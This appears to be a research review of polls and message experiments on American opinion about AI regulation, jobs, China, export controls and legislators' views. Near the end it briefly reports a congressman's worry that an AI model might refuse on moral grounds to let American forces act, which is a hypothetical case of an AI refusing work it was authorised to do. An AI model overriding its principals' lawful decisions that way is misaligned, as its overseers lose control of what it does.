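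Some participants also saw pictures. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with images of Skynet and Ultron, two murderous AIs from films. It was highest, at 2.70, when the optimistic sentence came with images of Alexa and Siri. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, so a frightening film image may affect opinion only when it supports a claim. The results fit Engagious's focus groups, where participants brought up science fiction after hearing about a real incident. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, so its results are mostly of historical interest.

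### Job losses and demand for government action

The largest experiment on messages about jobs had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran it between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none:

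- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to do both.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Respondents then answered yes or no to whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The table shows how each statement changed the results, in percentage points.

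| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The balanced statement is closest to what voters hear in a campaign, where both sides speak. It raised demand for intervention more than half as much as the pessimistic statement did, so the promise of new jobs did not cancel out the warning. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sentences fell between the optimistic and pessimistic groups and did not differ clearly from either.

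Wanting politicians to act did not reliably lead to support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, redistribution and education, though the evidence on constraints is borderline. Reading about AI and jobs, whatever the message, may have made people more likely to choose policies from a list.

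In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), an experiment on AI experts, the control group read a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk, while the other participants each read one of three warnings. Because everyone read about AI, reading about AI in general can't explain a difference between the groups.

The statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment were about the whole economy and did not make people more afraid for their own jobs. According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) instead showed workers videos of an AI model performing the task most central to their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

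Jobs may still be a weaker election issue than polls suggest. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and colleagues (2024) in which automation and AI raised support for candidates who promised to protect workers less than offshoring did. One possible reason is that voters can more easily blame someone for moving a factory abroad than for automating jobs.

### Saying yes to a petition and signing it

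Participants in the same experiment could choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or none. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign. They got a link to the petition at the end of the survey, and about 3% of the sample signed, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would.

The procedure probably caused some of the drop. The polling company did not allow the link next to the question, so people had to finish the survey and then open another website to sign. But signing through a campaigner's email takes similar effort. The researchers calculate that 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but this assumes that every American would receive the same invitation in similar circumstances, which no campaign could arrange.

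Stated intentions also gave a poor idea of which petition would do best:

| Petition | Willing to sign, as a share of the control group | Share of actual signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 17% | 36% |
| Balanced | 16% | 52% |
| Optimistic | 12% | 12% |

People said they would sign the pessimistic and balanced petitions at almost the same rate, but the balanced one received far more signatures. People may have been more comfortable publicly signing a moderate demand. In a follow-up survey, respondents associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear.

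Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but this is true of only two of their three statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what campaigners for regulation would say, made more people want government action but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The researchers could not tell whether it changed the number who actually signed, because they could not link signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read.

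### How fast the effects fade

Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months later. They found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy.

The follow-up was too small to show that the effect had disappeared completely. If the respondents were evenly divided among the four groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about five points. A remaining effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the original 6.7 points probably would not have. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government between the two surveys may also have weakened the effect of a short text about jobs.

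Battiston and colleagues cite Stantcheva (2023), which finds that the effects of messages that only bring a subject to mind fade sooner than those of messages that give people new information. If this holds for AI, the effect of describing a real incident should last longer than that of a general warning, though none of the experiments here has tested this. Repetition might also help effects last, since a real campaign would show people its message many times, while these participants read theirs once.

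### The ceiling on support

Messages can add little support to a policy that most people already favour. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards, so even a perfect message could add only 14 points. More generally, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = s(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share who already support the policy and *s* is the share of everyone else whom the message wins over, after subtracting any supporters it loses. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement added 6.7 points when 36% of people did not yet want intervention, so *s* was about 19%. The same rate of persuasion would give very different results for other policies:

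| Policy | Support before the message | Gain if *s* is 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 2.6 points |
| Some intervention by politicians | 64% | 6.7 points |
| A ban on more powerful AI, with standards as the alternative | 21% | 14.7 points |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because people who still oppose a popular policy are probably harder to persuade than average, and so are people who have just chosen a milder policy over a ban.

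Small gains are also hard to detect. A researcher needs about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 64% to 70.7%, and about 2,600 for a rise from 86% to 88.6%. In both cases the message persuades about 19% of the people who didn't already agree, but an experiment with a few hundred people per group could find "no effect".

The Harvard event had the same problem, since 93% of the audience already agreed with the extinction statement before Nate Soares spoke. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed. An audience like that would have included many more people for Soares to persuade.

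Because 86% of people already support safety standards, messages against them have more room to change opinion than messages in favour, so for popular policies the effect of counterarguments matters more than that of another supporting argument. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives mixed evidence on how easily support could fall. Their text about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about four points on a 200-point scale, just short of statistical significance. It raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15 points.

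The text about environmental costs shows that beliefs can change much more easily than support for regulation. It lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on the same kind of scale, but raised support for regulation by only five. A ceiling effect can explain part of this difference, since the control group already averaged 42 on regulation, compared with 9 on environmental impact. Support for regulation also depends on things the text did not address, such as trust in government. The message had almost the same effect whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. But both are fairly neutral messengers, so this result doesn't show that a technology executive or a politician would do as well.

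Researchers can get around the ceiling by measuring something less popular or more demanding, such as strong support, a stricter policy or a signature. They can also make people choose between options. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The proposals favoured either safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules.

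People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it could be due to chance. Americans also preferred government control to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

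A message could shift a 56 to 44 split substantially, but Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policies, not the description of AI's dangers. People who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly. This suggests that warnings could increase the preference but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not randomly vary how risky people thought AI was.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to messages about extinction, jobs, children or China and compared their support for the same policy. Campaigners need this comparison most, because without it nobody can tell whether a warning about jobs raises support for safety testing more than a warning about extinction does.

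Comparing separate experiments doesn't solve the problem, because their questions, countries and lengths of text all differed. Johanna's articles about extinction raised support for a federal agency, while Battiston and colleagues' statement about jobs raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. None of the experiments described here included a message devoted to harm to children, even though children came second in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. On China, GovAI's survey report (2019) has a section on communicating the dangers of an arms race, but it is nearly eight years old.

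Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2 came closest. Some people read about extinction and others about immediate harms, and both groups answered questions about AI policy. The public data could therefore show which topic produced more policy support. But the headlines about immediate harms covered several subjects, so this comparison would not isolate the effect of the headlines about jobs.

The cost of recruiting enough people may explain why nobody has run the full comparison. Telling two effective messages apart takes many more people than showing that one of them works. Suppose one message raises support to 71% and another to 68%. An experiment would need about 3,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With four messages and a control group, the total is about 18,500, more than in any of the experiments described here. A smaller experiment could still find large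 differences, but the effects measured so far give little reason to expect them.

### Predicting which messages will persuade

Researchers' own predictions suggest that it is hard to know in advance which messages will work, which is one reason campaigners need such experiments. Bingaman and colleagues set out six hypotheses about how their sentences and pictures would affect support for AI, and the results supported only one. Brodeur and colleagues registered ten main predictions about the direction of an effect, and the results supported about seven. Where predictions failed, the message had a smaller effect than expected or no detectable effect, and none clearly had the opposite effect.

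These researchers were predicting whether a message would have any effect, but campaigners have the harder task of predicting which of several plausible messages will have the largest effect. Professionals can get this wrong. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the firm Engagious writes that it "did not foresee" the need to add a real example of harm to its script.

A single example can't show how often professionals are wrong. Researchers could easily find out by asking campaign staff to write down their predictions before an experiment and comparing them with the results. They could also compare message tests with experimental results, starting with the MaxDiff ranking because campaigners already treat it as a guide to what will persuade people.

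## China and national security in polls and message tests

Technology executives have used the race framing to argue against regulating AI, while safety campaigners use the misuse framing to argue for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War," which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, addressed to Donald Trump the day after attending his inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen had already cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Many Americans accept both framings, so pollsters learn most when they test them against each other.

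### Misuse and support for testing

Fear of misuse is common. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 87% of adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within two decades. *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco) reports that 83% of Republican voters worried about adversaries, terrorists or criminals exploiting advanced AI, but the question, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed so many bad actors that few people could have said no. A message about a common fear also isn't necessarily the most compelling one, and weapons of mass destruction came only third in the Seismic ranking.

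In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Respondents read that supporters thought testing would catch serious risks before release, and that critics thought it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development.

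| Group | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Democrats | 56% | 28% | 15% |
| Republicans | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Independents | 56% | 21% | 23% |

Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats, which is unusual for a question about regulation. The gap could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about ten points. If it is real, Republicans may respond more to security arguments, or some Democrats may not want the Trump administration to run the tests. The second explanation is doubtful, because Democrats in the same poll were slightly more supportive than Republicans of compulsory government review.

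Listing weapons did not produce unusually high support. In the same survey, 65% supported a formal safety review that the institute described without mentioning weapons, and 71% supported a testing bill that mentioned "bad actors" but no particular weapon. These were different policies with different counterarguments, so the misuse framing could still have helped. But the results are no evidence that adding bioweapons to a campaign message about testing will make it more popular.

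The misuse framing did better when tested directly against the race framing. The institute told voters that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared that unreviewed models could create serious security risks. Voters preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on rapid development by 69% to 19%, including 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans who preferred safety review. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the safety option repeated the list of weapons, but the rapid development option didn't repeat the point about foreign competitors.

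### How much voters want to beat China

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control, and slightly under half gave one to competing with China. Fortune reports that Republicans gave more weight to competing with China than Democrats did. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave a high rating to promoting innovation, so the disagreement seems to be about rivalry with China more than about technology.

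Most Americans think it is important for their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults called U.S. leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who gives leadership a 6 probably thinks it is somewhat important, so RAND's 72% is comparable to Pew's 77% rather than its 43%, and the two surveys roughly agree.

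Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats gave leadership one of the top two ratings. The difference by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over doing so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Appeals to protect America's lead in AI also have to persuade people who think the country has already lost it. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. A message about catching up might suit these beliefs better than one about staying ahead.

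The word "race" seems to divide the parties further. In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, 49% of Republicans but only 21% of Democrats thought winning the AI race with China was very important. More Democrats (35%) chose the answer that AI is not a race and that "everyone benefits from technological progress". That answer includes an argument, which could have attracted people who simply like technology. The survey's chart shows voters overall evenly split on whether winning was at least somewhat important, but its summary gives the share who thought so as 54%.

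### When caution could mean falling behind

In its September poll, Politico asked about the trade-off that opponents of regulation emphasise. According to the passage Goddard quotes, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity. Many, particularly Trump voters, also wanted to keep a lead over countries including China. Reuters/Ipsos asked that month only whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and far more people said good.

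America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, measured the effect of the race argument more directly. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The results are undated but probably come from 2023.

| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After |
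|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid development | 66% | 50% |
| Allow rapid development | 19% | 33% |

The argument cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17, and support for limits fell by about a quarter. This is one of the largest shifts in any message test on AI, but the test had no control group, and respondents don't seem to have heard a reply to the argument. Some may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested they should. Still, the result is similar to that of a 2026 Napolitan News poll, in which regulation led by ten points when the question mentioned both strict rules and China.

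The only randomised evidence gives weaker support to the race argument. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of its 2019 report, describes an experiment in which one group read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Two other groups read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. The text about staying ahead had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%, but the similar warning with Hawking's had no clear effect. Because the experiment tested three texts on two outcomes, the one clear result could be due to chance.

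Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars in it. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of adding the text about staying ahead to that race framing, and repeating an argument people have just read may have little effect. The experiment was also about military spending, so it doesn't show how the argument affects support for safety laws.

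Naming China doesn't always reduce support for caution. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults in the 2025 Gallup survey wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. When Fox News gave voters the option of advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, 80% still preferred a careful approach. Speed had more support in the Fox poll than in Gallup's, but the Fox poll also had few undecided voters.

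*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a tougher test by the polling firm Change Research. Most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. A year earlier, stricter rules had majority support in every party when the stated drawback was that American companies might become less competitive globally. Republican support may have weakened since then, or Republicans may worry more about losing to China than about American companies losing sales.

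### Keeping chips from China

Fear of China is also an argument for export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, Republicans were the strongest supporters of each bill.

| Bill | What it would do | All voters | Republicans | Democrats |
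|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of exports to countries of concern | 66% | 72% | 63% |
| MATCH Act | Make allied countries match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 77% | 59% |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters add security checks and report signs of smuggling | 60% | 68% | 57% |

Opposition was 15% or less in each case. The MATCH Act, the only one whose summary names China, had the widest partisan gap, at 18 points. AI Policy Institute's *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls* (2026) shows that the MATCH Act question included no argument against the bill. The institute's earlier June survey did include the argument that controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries, and 64% still supported restricting exports to China, Russia and other adversaries.

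American Compass gave respondents more chances to choose a compromise. They first read an argument for selling AI chips to China and one for banning sales, and chose between them. They then heard the case for and against selling only chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to that option. Overall, 58% wanted a complete ban, 33% would sell only the older chips and 9% would sell the most advanced ones. Two thirds of Republicans and half of Democrats wanted the complete ban. American Compass campaigns for such a ban, but a two-step question with a middle option is a reasonably fair way to ask.

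American Compass also asked supporters of restrictions why they held that view. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, 18% that China steals technology from American companies, and 17% that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. The race argument also came last among people who would allow sales of older chips. So even support for a policy aimed at China seems to depend more on fear of what AI could do than on a wish to win the race.

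Export controls can therefore appeal to people who disagree about a slowdown. Voters who want America to build AI as fast as possible can support the controls because they hold China back, and those who fear AI can do so because the controls keep dangerous technology from one more government. But campaigners who use the race framing to promote export controls risk persuading listeners that America must not slow down.

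### AI weapons

Americans become more willing to build AI weapons if a rival builds them first. In the Gallup survey, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. Republicans supported these weapons more than Democrats did. Respondents were asked to assume that rivals already had the weapons, so the result probably overstates the effect of a politician's warning that rivals might build them.

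Describing a specific military use can also change people's responses. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud. Most leaned against AI when asked about its use in war, but when asked about the military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, more people expressed support than any other view. Slingshot attributes the shift to the difference between an abstract question and a specific case.

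The wording of the questions suggests other explanations. Before asking about AI in war, Slingshot Strategies told people that the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted it. That introduction was also specific, but it emphasised two unpopular uses. The question about Iran emphasised speed and described AI processing data. According to Slingshot, supporters distinguished between AI as a tool for analysis and AI as a decision-maker, so many may have been consistent when they accepted one and rejected the other. A specific case doesn't always help the military, since several opponents brought up the bombing of a girls' school.

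### Agreements that bind China

If Republicans resist a slowdown mainly because China might continue, an agreement that stopped both countries should narrow the partisan gap. No published poll seems to have tested this by asking about a slowdown with and without the condition that China also stops. Three polls on international agreements offer indirect evidence.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
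|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinating with other countries on AI instead of acting independently | About 60% | About 40% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Working with other countries on shared safety standards | 55% | 49% |
| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 77% | 75% |

The gap was smallest for the treaty, the only proposal that clearly included enforcement. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments from both sides. Most found it convincing that limits on America and its allies could give enemies the upper hand, but they still supported the treaty. Republicans in the Gallup survey were more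 willing than Democrats to build AI weapons, yet the parties hardly differed on banning them for everyone.

That fits the idea that Republicans object to one-sided restraint, but the survey's careful briefings could also explain it, because they may reduce partisan differences on any subject. The parties agreed almost as closely on the university's domestic proposals, including government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives (84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats). Support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%.

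The AI Policy Institute's question on shared standards included opponents' warning that agreements could slow America down while China continued without restrictions. Support was 23 points lower among Republicans and 17 points lower among Democrats than for the institute's domestic testing bill, which 72% of each party favoured. The warning about China may have caused some of this gap, but so may the prospect of foreign influence over American companies.

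Evidence from Republicans is encouraging for supporters of a deal. In the Engagious dial tests, some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but Engagious reports that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Rocco reports that 77% of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating AI rules directly with China. Trump's name probably helped, and the same proposal from a Democratic president might do much worse. American Compass found that 55% of voters who took a hard line on every China question it used to classify them still wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation at the May summit in Beijing, while 24% wanted more separation.

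Trust is a bigger obstacle. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that far fewer Americans trust China than the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A poll question that only adds "if China also stops" would leave out this doubt. Questions about inspections, or about what America would do if China cheated, would better indicate how people would respond in a real debate.

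Pollsters could test the idea cheaply by asking a random half of a sample about America slowing down alone and the other half about both countries slowing down under inspection. If the partisan gap were 20 points on the first question and five on the second, a poll of 1,400 Democrats and Republicans, with about 350 from each party answering each question, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change, before allowing for weighting.

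### Whether the race framing could divide the parties

The argument that China will turn AI into a partisan issue starts from the fact that Democrats and Republicans differ more on questions about rivalry than on questions about safety. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In the same Fox News poll, the parties were about 20 points apart on coordinating with other countries. The gap was also about 20 points on American leadership in the Pew survey, and it was larger on winning the AI race in the American Compass survey.

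Republican politicians can also argue, as Trump already does, that losing to China would be worse than the dangers of AI. For a Republican voter who worries about losing control of AI, accepting that argument is easier than deciding that the worry was foolish, and it still allows them to oppose a slowdown. This would explain why Politico found broad agreement that the risk is serious but a difference over what to give up for safety.

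However, concern about hostile countries doesn't necessarily make Republicans oppose regulation. They were at least as supportive as Democrats of security testing, and more supportive of export controls. The AI Policy Institute asked whether it mattered more to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage, or to give developers freedom to innovate. Large majorities in both parties chose the first (77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans). The question combined two security goals, so the answers don't show which one people were endorsing, but they do show that both parties accept restrictions on companies for the sake of security.

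Most Republicans have also preferred caution in several questions that mentioned international competition. TIME reported in 2024 that three quarters of both parties preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. In Fox's December 2025 poll, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to forge ahead, but most still wanted caution. A before-and-after test by America's New Majority Project suggests that the race argument can persuade people across the political spectrum. Support for rapid development rose by 15 points among the voters the group calls its "New Majority" and by 14 points among Americans as a whole. Those groups are not the same as the parties, though, and the test probably came before Trump took up the argument as president.

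The race framing is still more likely than the others to divide the parties, because they already differ on it and leading Republicans use it. Whether it divides them over safety laws may depend on which policies politicians use it to argue for or against. If they cite China mainly to oppose domestic testing, Republican voters will have a reason to stop supporting testing, which most of them now favour. Republicans could instead come to support some restrictions on AI companies more strongly than Democrats do if politicians use the framing to argue for chip controls and secure laboratories. In the institute's June survey, 71% of Republicans already favoured requiring companies to protect advanced models from foreign governments, compared with 65% of Democrats.

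## What officials, legislators and AI experts say

Researchers have surveyed politicians about AI far less often than they have surveyed voters. The samples are small, and staff often answer for the politicians they work for. In these surveys, support for regulating AI appears to be about as common among officials as among the public. Officials seem to disagree mainly about who should regulate it and how strictly.

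### Local officials and state legislators

Researchers questioned local US policymakers about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Most supported government oversight, including policies on data privacy and on unemployment caused by AI. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI, so their views may have been no firmer than the public's.

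State legislators gave similar answers even earlier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report a survey that began in December 2021. Of the 129 who took part, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties agreed about the risks but not about how strict the rules should be:

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, and innovation must take them more seriously | 76% | 70% |
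| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |

The survey included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 18 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is therefore probably real. The researchers found no significant difference between the parties on several other questions, but a survey this small could easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 points.

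A bigger problem is that the legislators who answered may be unusually interested in AI. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and fewer than 2% responded. If a tenth of legislators followed AI closely, and 10% of those replied compared with 1% of the rest, the response rate would be 1.9% and more than half of the replies would come from the legislators who follow AI closely. The respondents resembled other legislators in sex and length of service, though more of them were Republicans, but such comparisons can't reveal a difference in interest. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policymakers, avoids this problem by analysing the published reports of state committees on AI. However, a committee publishes what its members are willing to sign, which may not be what they think.

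A newer survey has a much higher response rate but covers only one state. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll answered by 40 members of the Ohio legislature, about three in ten. Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to. Republicans preferred state to federal regulation by 40% to 28%, and 8% wanted no regulation. The percentages imply that only 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans answered, so the 8% who wanted no regulation were two Republicans.

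Only four of the Ohio legislators (10%) said they saw AI mainly in terms of lost jobs. Jobs came first in the Seismic Foundation's test of messages on the public, so this framing may work better on voters than on legislators. However, the poll asked for each legislator's primary view of AI, and someone who sees it mainly as a way to save time could still find a warning about unemployment convincing.

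### From survey answers to votes

Legislators can agree with a principle in an anonymous survey and then vote against a bill that applies it. Jacobson and colleagues compared their survey with four AI bills that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

Idaho's bill concerned software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill originally required proof that it was not. Opponents disputed that the bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to prove fairness but kept the one on public access, and the bill then passed unanimously.

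In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing, which required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. In the survey, however, 45% of legislators supported compulsory risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant difference by party. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified against the bill, while civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. The next year, some Republicans voted for a stricter bill on facial recognition, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six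 academics had testified in favor of the facial recognition bill, but none had testified about the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills attract both parties when they address a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, and divide them when they revive an old dispute, such as racial discrimination. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for moving AI into whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. Their explanation fits all four bills, but the bills also differed in their subject, their opponents and how much they demanded of business, and four cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The researchers also chose only bills that passed, so they may have missed the arguments that stop a bill.

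### Congress, lobbyists and British MPs

Surveys of Congress mostly reach staff. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* reports an undated survey, probably from 2023 or early 2024 judging by the bills it asks about. Staff answered for "the member of Congress you work for", and 63% said their member thought it important for that Congress to prioritise legislation on AI's risks (71% in Democratic offices and 55% in Republican ones). Such answers may describe a view the member doesn't have. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else.

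HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of congressional aides chose government over private industry to regulate AI, including 96% of aides to Democrats and 77% of aides to Republicans. However, the 86% is only the midpoint of the two parties' figures. The survey also reports 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger aides, so the true total should be at least 88%, which would mean that most respondents worked for Democrats. The question offered only two answers, and few people would leave regulation entirely to industry. Still, the 23% of Republican aides who chose industry were a larger minority than the two Ohio legislators who wanted no regulation.

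On whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, there are figures for several groups:

| Group | Federal government | Both | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional aides, around January 2026 | 37% | 57% | 3% |
| Lobbyists and policy leaders, March 2026 | 71% | 26% | 1% |
| Likely voters, June 2026 | 16% | 50% | 20% |

The first row comes from a second survey of aides described by HillFaith, in which aides' answers were almost identical across parties. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) surveyed the 187 people in the second row, who hold senior jobs at companies, trade associations, non-profits and think tanks. The voter figures come from the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which "both" meant letting states make rules only until Congress passes a law.

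Lobbyists were the most likely to want Congress in charge, perhaps because national companies find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty. Wording could explain some of the difference between lobbyists and aides. According to Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), the aides could choose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, a description that is hard to object to. The lobbyists' option had the two levels sharing the work equally.

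Few people in Washington have expected Congress to act on any of this:

| Survey | AI measure | Thought it likely to pass | Thought online protections for children likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2023 or early 2024 | AI regulation | 13% | No figure |
| 85 senior staff, November 2025 | Preemption of state AI rules | 25% | 40% |
| Lobbyists and policy leaders, March 2026 | AI standards | 10% | 45% |
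| Senior staff, April 2026 | A federal AI framework | 11% | 43% |

The last row, from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), contains predictions, not preferences, but they show that it can mean little when a member calls AI legislation important. Online child protection did much better each time, which fits the high ranking of children in the Seismic test, although those protections were not mainly about AI.

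Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) also suggests that a jobs framing could divide Congress. In it, 95% of Democratic staff were concerned that layoffs at large companies would continue and spread, compared with 56% of Republican staff. The question did not mention AI, and Republicans may have taken it as criticism of President Trump's economy.

Members of Congress sometimes voice their own fears about AI. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion in April that took "a turn toward the existential". Most of the worries it attributes to named members were more specific. A Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might give chatbots sensitive data. One Republican asked about banning AI-generated pornography of real people, and another feared that an AI model might refuse on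 moral grounds to let American forces kill. These concerns resemble the mix that pollsters find among voters, but a few members at one meeting can't represent Congress.

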